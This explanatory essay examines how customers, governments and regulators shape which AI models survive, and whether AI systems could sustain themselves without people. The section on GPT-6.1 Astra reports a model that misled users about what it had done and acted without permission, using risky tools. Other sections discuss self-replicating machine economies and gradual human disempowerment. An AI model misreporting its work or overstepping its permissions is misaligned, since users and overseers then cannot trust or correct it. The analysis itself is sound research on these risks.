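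Suppose two AI developers each take in $120 million a month and spend $100 million. One gets 60% of its revenue, or $72 million, from a single bank. If the bank leaves, the developer runs a loss of $52 million a month, and its $300 million reserve gives it less than six months to replace the income. The other developer has 100 customers paying $1.2 million each. It would run a loss only if 17 of them left, so no single customer can dictate what its models do.

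The bank's threat to leave is weaker if other firms are waiting for the same chips, because the developer could resell the capacity within days. It is also weaker if the bank has signed a three-year contract, or has built so much software around the model that leaving would hurt the bank too. The developer with 100 customers is less protected by having many buyers if one regulator can forbid all of them to buy.

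Pfeffer and Salancik drew partly on Salancik's questions to American defence contractors about their programmes for hiring women. Firms that depended more on government sales tended to give more responsive answers. The government was a customer of these firms, but a government also controls permission to sell in its country, which an AI developer cannot get from anyone else.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

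The US Department of Defense had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it signed a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That September it demanded access to the model for "all lawful uses", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In a later court petition described in the article, Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

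The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records the actions the government took against Anthropic on 27 February and 3 March 2026. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using the company's products and designated it a supply-chain risk to national security. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

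The formal letter was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of defence contracts, so contractors could still use the model for other work. He also offered to supply the military at nominal cost while it switched to other systems.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 26 March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) blocked the order to federal agencies. In August it ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, but it left the department free to choose its AI supplier.

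On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's control over its own supply during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Department of War had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing military work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

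Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court hadn't decided by 20 November. Morse (2026) expected the court to rehear the case because it had overturned similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

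By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. Thubron writes in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that contractors must certify that they don't use Claude in military work but may use it elsewhere, and that other federal agencies may still buy it.

### What the ban cost

Anthropic told investors that government agencies supply less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. One percent of the $33.3 billion it took in from January to September 2026 would be $333 million. Its third-quarter revenue alone was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025, so losing the Pentagon as a customer had no visible effect on the total.

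Sales might have grown even faster without the dispute. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned of customers delaying or forgoing purchases, or demanding extra protection in their contracts. A researcher could measure the dispute's effect by comparing Anthropic's sales to defence contractors with its sales to similar firms that have no military work, before and after March, but Anthropic doesn't publish that breakdown.

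Resource dependence theory predicts this outcome. The Pentagon supplied a small share of Anthropic's revenue, and the company had more demand than it could serve, so it kept its two restrictions and lost the account. The Pentagon also had alternatives, and announced a deal with OpenAI at about the time it broke with Anthropic. Military demand therefore affected which models the military used, but it didn't change Claude and had little effect on which models other customers could buy.

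Another department, Commerce, exercised far more power over Anthropic in June, when it restricted exports of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to the whole world. Mint reports that Anthropic disabled both for all its customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored the models. Demand could not have kept them in service in the meantime, because only the department could give the permission Anthropic needed.

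The order may also have affected unreleased models. Fortune (2026) quoted David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, who said such interventions have a "chilling effect" on research. He thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model if the government could halt billions of dollars in sales.

### DeepSeek after the bans

Governments have acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek mostly by restricting its app. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Australia, Taiwan and several American states soon barred it from government devices, and the Czech government did the same in July. Most of these orders applied only to public bodies, so private citizens could still use the app.

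South Korea halted new downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025 but allowed them again in April, after the company had revised its privacy policy. The government changed how the company handled personal data, but not the model's answers.

DeepSeek's model weights were harder to restrict because the company had published them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told American senators in May 2025 that the company's employees weren't allowed to use the DeepSeek app, partly because it stored data in China. But Microsoft was already renting out DeepSeek's R1 model from its own data centres. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 to answer questions on subjects that China censors and released the result as R1 1776. Western objections to the app helped create a market for modified copies of the model.

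DeepSeek also kept a large following where governments hadn't banned it. Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, estimated in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) that DeepSeek's share of use was 89% in China and 43% in Russia. These figures don't show that the bans pushed DeepSeek into new markets, because China was always likely to be its largest market and several American developers don't offer their services in Russia. But the bans didn't stop its growth among developers, since DeepSeek's models were the most used open-weight family on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025.

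### Humanlike characters in China

In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. Providers would have to remind users that they are talking to a machine and prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user threatened suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation. Children would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship.

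Shortly before the final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable humanlike custom agents on their services, according to the South China Morning Post article *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). The rules ended these personas, but the companies' underlying models stayed in use. Users could take a saved description to another chatbot, but not the history stored only on the old service.

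The draft had allowed humanlike services to continue with safeguards, so the companies may have removed more than the regulator wanted. At five minutes each, reviewing a million user-written characters would take more than 83,000 hours. If the characters bring in little money, a company has good reason to drop them all, including the harmless ones. A rule meant to change behaviour can therefore lead companies to remove systems, and removing those with the fewest paying users costs them the least.

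### The European Union's new power

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task. The Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It would normally request documents and discuss remedies first, and it can also test the model.

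A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous year, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue is $138 million. A fine in 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue and could reach about $1.5 billion if the company's fourth quarter matches its third.

No model appears to have left the European market under this power, which was less than four months old in late November, but the power could still influence what developers release. Suppose a developer earns $50 million a year in Europe, and the Commission wants a safeguard that costs $5 million a year to run, whether it is in one version of the model or all of them. A separate European version would cost another $4 million to maintain. The developer can leave Europe and lose $50 million, build the separate version for $9 million, or add the safeguard everywhere for $5 million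 plus any sales it loses in other countries. It will add the safeguard everywhere if those lost sales cost it less than $4 million.

A small developer that earns only $3 million in Europe would leave instead. The same rule can therefore change one company's model worldwide and push another's out of Europe.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can stop a model before any customer or regulator can influence the decision. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but cancelled in late September because it fell short of the company's safety standards. OpenAI gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

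The model OpenAI cancelled had qualities that customers pay for. It wrote better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and handled complex jobs on its own, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also sometimes continued a task without asking the user, and used outside tools when that could be risky.

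OpenAI cancelled the release but kept the model. It hopes to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model, which is the product of the long first stage of training, before further training shapes how a model behaves with users. If $50 million of the imaginary $54 million training run had been spent on the base model, a developer that reused it would have to repeat only $4 million of the work. The base model can therefore survive in later models even though the public will never use this version.

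In this case, OpenAI selected against deception at some cost in sales. The cost was limited because customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, released only weeks earlier. OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Digital Trends notes that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents and that Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have made the same decision without this scrutiny, and it could only reject faults that its tests detected.

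In these cases, institutions were much more effective at closing markets to a model than at eliminating it. They removed Claude from the Pentagon and DeepSeek's app from Italian app stores, but as far as anyone knows, no model's weights were lost. There is less evidence that they changed how models behave. Anthropic kept the restrictions that the Pentagon objected to, and OpenAI has yet to show that its next model deceives users less. Famous disputes may understate this influence, though, because a developer that quietly changes a model to satisfy a large client has no reason to announce it.

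### Models that taxpayers fund

Governments can also sustain models that the market wouldn't support. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They published its weights, training methods and the means to reconstruct its training data. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and covers more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh.

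In their technical report, the developers estimate that the larger model could be trained in about 90 days on 4,096 chips. At $2.50 per chip-hour, this would cost $22 million, but they used a publicly owned supercomputer and didn't have to recover the money from customers. The board that oversees the federal universities has also granted 20 million Swiss francs to the institute behind the project for 2025 to 2028.

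Anyone can download Apertus for free. The telecoms company Swisscom offers it to businesses, and the non-profit Public AI runs a free chat service on computing that its partners donate. The audience is tiny compared with ChatGPT's, but serving it needn't cost much. An eight-chip machine at $14,400 a month costs about $173,000 a year, a small fraction of the institute's 5 million francs in annual funding.

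Whether Apertus is an exception to claim (b) depends on what the Swiss public gets for its money. The universities use the model for research and teaching, and officials value having one that doesn't depend on a foreign company. If the board keeps paying for those benefits, the model has an economic role without many customers, as a public library does. Its role is less secure than a library's because a newer open-weight model from another country could provide most of the same benefits for free.

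BLOOM, an older public model, may show what happens when the project ends. More than 1,000 researchers helped create it, and its 176 billion weights were trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022 with a computing grant worth about €3 million. Newer models soon did better with far fewer weights, and most developers switched to them. BLOOM is still free to download, but anyone who wants to run it has to find the chips. Apertus will face the same difficulty if its funders lose interest after 2028.

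## Could AI systems sustain themselves without human customers?

Customers, investors, taxpayers, volunteers and thieves have all kept AI systems running, and all of them are people or organizations that people run. AI systems that sold only to each other would still earn their resources, so claim (b) could hold for them, but human demand would no longer determine which of them survived.

An AI economy without human customers would have to replace people both as buyers of what AI systems produce and as the workers who make their chips, generate their power and repair the equipment. AI systems could take over one role without the other. For example, AI agents might trade with each other in a data centre that human electricians keep running, or a fully automated industrial complex might belong to one billionaire and sell nothing.

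*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario called the Production Web, in which software takes over buying first. A manufacturer's software orders parts every few seconds based on constantly updated forecasts. Where robots can't do a job, the software hires people through gig-work apps and tells them by phone which boxes to carry to which loading dock. This economy could continue with few human customers, but it would stop if people stopped doing these jobs.

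### Why AI depends on human industry

Chips are the hardest part to replace. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, showing that making a chip can take more than 1,000 steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that a handful of firms control several stages of the process, and that one stage can't substitute for another. For example, the Dutch company ASML is uniquely important for the most advanced circuit-printing machines, and the Taiwanese company TSMC is central to manufacturing advanced chips. If 5% of an AI system's chips failed each year and nobody made new ones, half would be gone in about 14 years, though the power supply would fail long before then.

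Blair Fix made a more sweeping argument in 2023 on his blog, Economics from the Top Down. He asks what an AI eats for breakfast. A person's breakfast depends on farmers and lorry drivers, and on a digestive system that evolution has refined over billions of years. Evolution rewards the ability to survive and reproduce, which bacteria have and ChatGPT lacks, and most of that ability has nothing to do with conscious thought. Fix concludes that machines could match living things at sustaining themselves only by evolving, perhaps for a billion years, from something as simple as an artificial cell.

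Fix is right that AI depends on people today, but his timescale doesn't follow from that. People and machines together mine ore, make chips and build power stations, and people designed most of those processes within the last two centuries. AI systems would have to take over the human share of this work, which is a smaller task than reinventing metabolism. They have already taken over some of it. Fix used driving as his example of a humble skill that machines struggled to learn, and driverless taxis now carry passengers.

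Part of his argument still holds despite this reply. The journalist Timothy B. Lee compares robots to aeroplanes, which outdo birds in some respects, though nobody knows how to build one that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird. A worn-out motor in a robot's elbow also has to go back to the factory, because it can't heal itself as a cut finger does.

### How many people would AI need?

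In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proposed a test for AI self-sufficiency. A population of AI systems passes if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. At first the systems would have to keep the power stations running and repair their data centres. They could make some extra copies by using their chips more efficiently, but eventually they would need robots to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power stations. Ability alone isn't enough, because an AI that could run a power station would still fail if people did the maintenance and there were no robots on site.

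Nobody has counted how many people today's AI systems depend on. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a published conversation between Cotra and Lee, Cotra guesses tens of millions, and Lee doesn't dispute it. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it falls. She suggests that a few thousand people might one day be enough if millions of robots worked alongside them. Lee thinks that is far too low because the remaining human jobs are spread all over the world. Even if a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be there for the other 1%.

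Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Much of this disagreement is about robots. Factories already produce thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but these aren't very useful yet. Cotra mostly blames the software that controls them, so she expects better AI to make the existing bodies much more valuable. Lee blames the bodies as well, particularly their hands, batteries and repair bills. Six years before the conversation, he had seen small delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot that can do what a person does to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable ones.

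Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving behind the machines and textbooks, restarting production could take decades, because thousands of workers know unwritten details such as which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

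### An economy that builds its own workers

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast production could grow if machines did all the work. It uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder replaces human workers with robots and chips, which the economy must also produce, and calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow. In this model, output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

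The present economy grows far more slowly because it can't manufacture workers. A new factory is of little use without people to staff it, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. An automated economy could put almost everything into expansion, and robots would add little to the cost. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced $30 of labour an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

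This estimate covers growth after full automation, so it can't show whether or when that will happen. Binder says that current AI isn't close to doing everything people do. He also expects growth to start slowly, because even if AI that capable arrived today, doubling electricity generation would take about four years. Human workers might crowd into factories in the meantime.

Binder argues that a few tasks that only people can do wouldn't limit growth much. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. But an economy that grows quickly can still depend on people. If they did 1% of the work, production could grow a hundredfold by the same reasoning, and it would still stop if they all left. So Binder could be right about growth even if Lee is right about the mine in Chile.

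Human labour would probably remain important in the early stages of a machine economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) identifies control and cost as the main barriers to capable robots, and predicts that people will help build the first ones. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will direct human workers before fully automated factories take over, because directing people requires no advance in robotics. A machine economy off Earth would take much longer. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) estimates that it is several decades to a century away, even with much better robots.

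### When software decides how much to reinvest

Binder's economy could feed people well or expand at full speed, depending on how much of its output goes into new machines. He expects the countries and companies that own the machines to decide. The economists Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, look at what might happen if the machines' software decided instead. Their model has an amount of hardware, H, and a fixed supply of electricity, E, which they set at 1. Together these produce an output F(H, E), which can become either new hardware or goods for people to consume. The hardware needs replacing in every round, so people get

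C = F(H, E) − H

Software controls each machine and contains a number, h. The machine makes new machines until it has made h of them, then uses its remaining capacity to make consumption goods. It installs an exact copy of its software on every new machine. People decide only how much electricity each machine gets.

To see how this works, suppose that F(H, E) = 4HE/(H + E). With E = 1, output is 4H/(H + 1).

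| Machines (H) | Output | Used to replace machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

People do best with one unit of hardware. It produces 2, of which 1 replaces the machine and 1 is left to consume. Each extra machine beyond that produces less than it costs to replace, and with three units of hardware the machines use everything they make to replace themselves. (The example relaxes one boundary condition in the paper, which requires the first trickle of electricity to be infinitely productive. Here it yields four units of output per unit of electricity.)

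At the best point, every machine has h = 1 and makes one copy of itself. Suppose a small error creates a few machines with h = 1.1, each of which makes 1.1 copies but only 0.9 units of consumption goods. Whether they spread depends on what buyers know about them.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, prices can stop machines that copy themselves too much from spreading. In the example, a unit of electricity and an ordinary machine each cost 1. The ordinary machine's owner pays 1 for the machine and 1 for power, sells the copy for 1 and the consumption goods for 1, and breaks even. Suppose buyers pay nothing for machines that copy themselves too much. The owner of an h = 1.1 machine gets it for free but still pays 1 for power, and can sell only the 0.9 units of goods. Running the machine would lose money, so the owner leaves it unplugged and it makes no copies. But if the faulty machines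 sold for the same price as ordinary ones, they would spread even though everyone could recognise them.

If buyers know nothing about the software, they have to pay the same price for every machine and give each the same electricity. The number of faulty machines then grows by 10% each generation, while the others only replace themselves. Faulty machines would go from one in 1,000 to one in 100 in about 24 generations.

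### Why small deviations escape

Ely and Szentes's main result is about the case in between, where buyers can see roughly how many machines a seller has made. The reading is out by a random error of up to a in either direction. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so any reading between 1 − a and 1 + a looks normal. At worst, buyers scrap every machine with a higher reading. A faulty machine then leaves, on average, at least

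h · G(1 + a − h)

surviving copies, where G gives the probability that the error is small enough for the reading to look normal. The fault spreads if this is more than 1.

The table shows what happens if the probability of an error falls linearly with its size, reaching zero at 0.1.

| Extra copies made | Chance of detection | Surviving copies per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
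| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.00095 |

A machine that makes 10% too many copies soon dies out, but one that makes 1% too many spreads. Making the fault ten times smaller also makes its advantage ten times smaller, but it makes detection a hundred times less likely. Ely and Szentes express this with the rate at which survival changes as h rises:

G(1 + a − h) − h · g(1 + a − h)

where g is the probability density of the error. As h gets close to 1, the first term approaches 1 and the second approaches 0, so a small enough fault always pays.

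The efficient outcome is therefore unstable if the readings are even slightly inaccurate. In the only stable outcome, machines make nothing but machines. In the example, three units of hardware share the electricity and each makes exactly one copy of itself. Machines and electricity are worth nothing, and people consume nothing.

### How far to trust the model

The result depends on how errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume a continuous probability density, which falls smoothly to zero at the largest possible error. If all errors up to 0.1 are equally likely instead, a machine that makes 1% too many copies has a 5% chance of detection. It then leaves only 0.96 surviving copies on average if buyers scrap the ones they detect. Smaller faults also die out. A sharp limit on the error can therefore protect the efficient outcome, even with imperfect readings.

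Instability can also develop very slowly. In the table, the fault that makes 1% too many copies would take about 140 generations to double its numbers. With readings ten times as accurate, the most successful fault would take nearly 14,000 generations. These figures assume that buyers scrap every fault they detect, and faults spread faster if buyers are more lenient. If a generation lasted a year, people would have plenty of time to notice that they had less to consume. The paper also doesn't trace the path from the efficient outcome to the machine-only one.

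In most real factories, machines don't pass on their own software. A manufacturer can install an approved version and check that the file hasn't changed. This would stop random errors, most of which would break the software anyway, but not a fault in the approved version. If a developer trained a new model that slightly favoured building more computers, every copy would have the fault, and buyers would have no machines without it for comparison.

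People in the model can't rewrite software or pass laws. They can unplug machines, but by the machine-only stage the remaining machines would rebuild the stock. If people switched off two of the three units of hardware in the example, the remaining one would get all the electricity and make two machines. Those two would make 2.67, and the stock would climb back towards 3. People would have to replace the software as well, which real governments and owners could do if they still had engineers who understood it. The model therefore gives stronger support to the claim that prices alone may fail than to the claim that people would end up with nothing.

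### Could a superintelligence be economically useless?

Ely and Szentes assume that people want what the machines make. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) drew attention early that year for suggesting that an AI far more capable than people might sell them nothing. The paper models money moving between agents, which can be people, AI systems or whole countries. In each round, every agent divides its money in fixed proportions between other agents' products and its own, and keeps what it spends on its own. Each agent tries to maximize its average benefit per round over an unlimited future.

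With two agents, A's long-run benefit is

V = q[pb + (1 − p)a] / (p + q)

where p is the share of A's money that it spends on B, q is the share of B's money that it spends on A, a is A's benefit from a dollar spent on itself and b is its benefit from a dollar spent on B. The total amount of money, set at 1 here, never changes.

Suppose Ann gets a benefit of 1 from each dollar she spends on her own work and 1.8 from each dollar she spends on an AI's, and the AI spends everything on Ann. They have $100 in total. If Ann buys nothing from the AI, she ends up with all the money and a benefit of 100 per round. If she buys everything from it, they have $50 each on average and her benefit is 90 per round. Buying from the AI leaves her better off only if its work is worth more than twice as much to her per dollar as her own, because she then has half as much money to spend.

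If trade would less than double either side's benefit, the only equilibrium is for both to buy from themselves. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own spending. Buying from themselves is still an equilibrium when trade would make both much better off, because an agent that nobody buys from never gets back what it spends elsewhere.

The result about superintelligence comes from a version with two powerful AI agents and two people. The AI agents offer every buyer more for a dollar than either person does, so the agents never buy from the people. Any dollar a person spends on the AI agents therefore never returns to the people. The people end up buying only from each other or themselves, and get no benefit from the AI.

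Another example in the paper shows how much getting money back matters in the model. An agent can buy from a supplier that offers 9.8 units of benefit per dollar or from one that offers 1. It does best by spending everything on the worse supplier, which returns half its own money to the agent each round, while the better one returns only 1%. But the paper's numbers work out to only a slightly higher benefit per round with the worse supplier (0.274) than with the better one (0.271).

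The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Money can't grow, agents can't change their spending as they get richer or poorer, and a near-term benefit counts for nothing against an endless one later. In this model, a dying woman who spent her last $100 on a cure would be making a mistake. Prices don't adjust either. If people ran short of money, they would normally charge less, and a dollar would buy more of their work. The model also treats all products as one kind, which leaves out the usual reason for trade between unequal partners. An AI might be better than any person at both accounting and gardening and still hire a gardener if its time was worth more on accounts. And if people own shares in the AI agents, some of the money comes back to them as dividends.

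Cai and colleagues list discounting, a growing money supply and different kinds of product as future work. In November, *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026), by a partly overlapping team, presented a more general framework that includes chance and in which agents' choices can depend on factors such as their current wealth. Cai and colleagues' original result mainly identifies a risk for communities that keep buying from outside AI suppliers and have nothing those suppliers want.

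### A town run by 100 agents

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, September 2026) placed 100 language-model agents in a simulation of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents could work shifts and buy from 762 businesses, and some owned a business and could set its prices and wages. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks.

Simulations of this kind can create or lose money through programming errors, so Regmi and colleagues checked the accounts. Money could enter only through spending by simulated tourists or a government account, and leave only through the government account. The change in each agent's balance had to match its transactions exactly. All 91 runs used in the study passed.

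The researchers then compared runs with few tourists to runs in which tourists arrived 12 times as often.

| Measure | Few tourists | Many tourists |
|---|---|---|
| Tourist spending (rupees) | 87,639 | 1,133,633 |
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 |
| Businesses that made a sale | 304 | 458 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% |

Revenue was 4.6 times as high with many tourists, but wages were almost the same. Subtracting the tourists' spending from revenue leaves about 200,000 rupees in both cases, so the agents themselves bought hardly anything extra.

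Giving agents money directly didn't help either. In some runs, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen simulated days later, the agents still had 96.7% of the money. They had spent an estimated 3–4%, while studies of human households find that people typically spend 20–50% of a windfall. If each agent spends 4% of what it receives, a 5,000-rupee gift leads to only about 208 rupees of purchases in total, including later purchases by agents who earn that money, compared with 5,000 rupees if each spends 50%.

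The immediate cause was that the agents rarely used the controls they had. They changed a price about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 actions, and nothing in the simulation made wages rise when business was good. Regmi and colleagues say the design made prices sticky, and they didn't test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would have been enough. Using a different model changed every outcome they measured, so the result may not apply to other models. Most runs were also short, and in the few longer ones, agents changed places in the wealth ranking more often.

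The town relied on outsiders for the two things an AI economy needs, customers and computing. Sales growth depended on tourists, and the agents never paid for the 21.5 billion tokens they used. The town's results don't show that AI systems can't form a working market, but they support a warning in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that slight differences between human and AI behaviour can have magnified effects across an economy. Human shopkeepers also leave prices alone for weeks, but most would react to a twelvefold rise in tourists.

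### If economies and states need people less

Businesses make what people will pay for, and most people earn their money by working for businesses. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could break this circle without rebelling or suddenly becoming more capable. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy and pay for labour about 60%. If AI does more of the work, a smaller share of the money goes to workers, and their demand has less influence on what gets produced. This is claim (c) applied to the whole economy.

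Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people keep an economy or a state working for them. People do so deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do so without trying, because these institutions can't function without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

In a mild outcome, people would become unimportant but might live well on dividends or government payments while AI systems commanded a growing share of resources. In a worse one, demand from data centres and automated factories would push up the price of land and energy until some people could no longer afford necessities. If a household had $1,000 a month for energy and food, and competition from AI doubled the price of both, it could buy only half as much, and cheaper entertainment and medical advice wouldn't make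 up for that.

States have also needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is a large part of why governments extended political rights and paid for schools. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and defended by drones would have less reason to do either. Binder compares such a state to one funded by oil, whose rulers depend less on their citizens and often ignore them.

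In a blog post, Fix objects to the economic part. He argues that companies' revenue comes from wages, so if machines caused mass unemployment, sales would collapse and companies would stop buying machines. This would be true if one company employed everyone, but when there are many firms, each can gain by automating even if all of them lose when everyone does it. A firm that replaces a $50,000 worker with a $10,000 machine saves $40,000, while the worker's lost spending is spread over hundreds of other firms. Yang and colleagues describe a model by Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) in which competition pushes firms to automate too much in this way. Revenue also needn't come only from consumers. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, most of the output is machinery, materials, energy and factories.

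Another objection is that people would notice and vote for redistribution while they still had power, for example by taxing AI companies or giving every citizen shares in them. Many democracies spend heavily on pensions, which shows that retired people can keep their influence without working or serving in the army. Norway has lived partly on oil for decades and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the pressures reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and a country that holds back risks falling behind one that doesn't.

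Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if every AI system faithfully did what its owner wanted, because owners under competitive pressure may want things that weaken everyone else's position. For example, a company's obedient AI will help it cut its staff.

People may also give up their skills before machines can fully replace them. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to invest less in training once they think a job will disappear. An example from Yang and colleagues shows why this can be a mistake even for the worker. An unskilled worker gains 15 by handing a training task to AI, or 10 by doing it personally with a 30% chance of becoming skilled. Skilled workers can solve new problems worth 100 that the AI can't. The worker therefore gains more on average by doing the training task personally, but one who looks only at today's earnings will hand it over.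 The numbers are invented, and the advantage disappears if AI learns to solve the new problems too.

The argument about states may be the easiest part to test before full automation. Wages could fall to a much smaller share of income in some democracies than in others. If governments in the first group then became less responsive to ordinary voters, after accounting for earlier differences between the countries, that would support Kulveit and colleagues' argument. If voters there instead used elections to secure a share of AI income, that would suggest political rights can outlast the economic need that helped create them.
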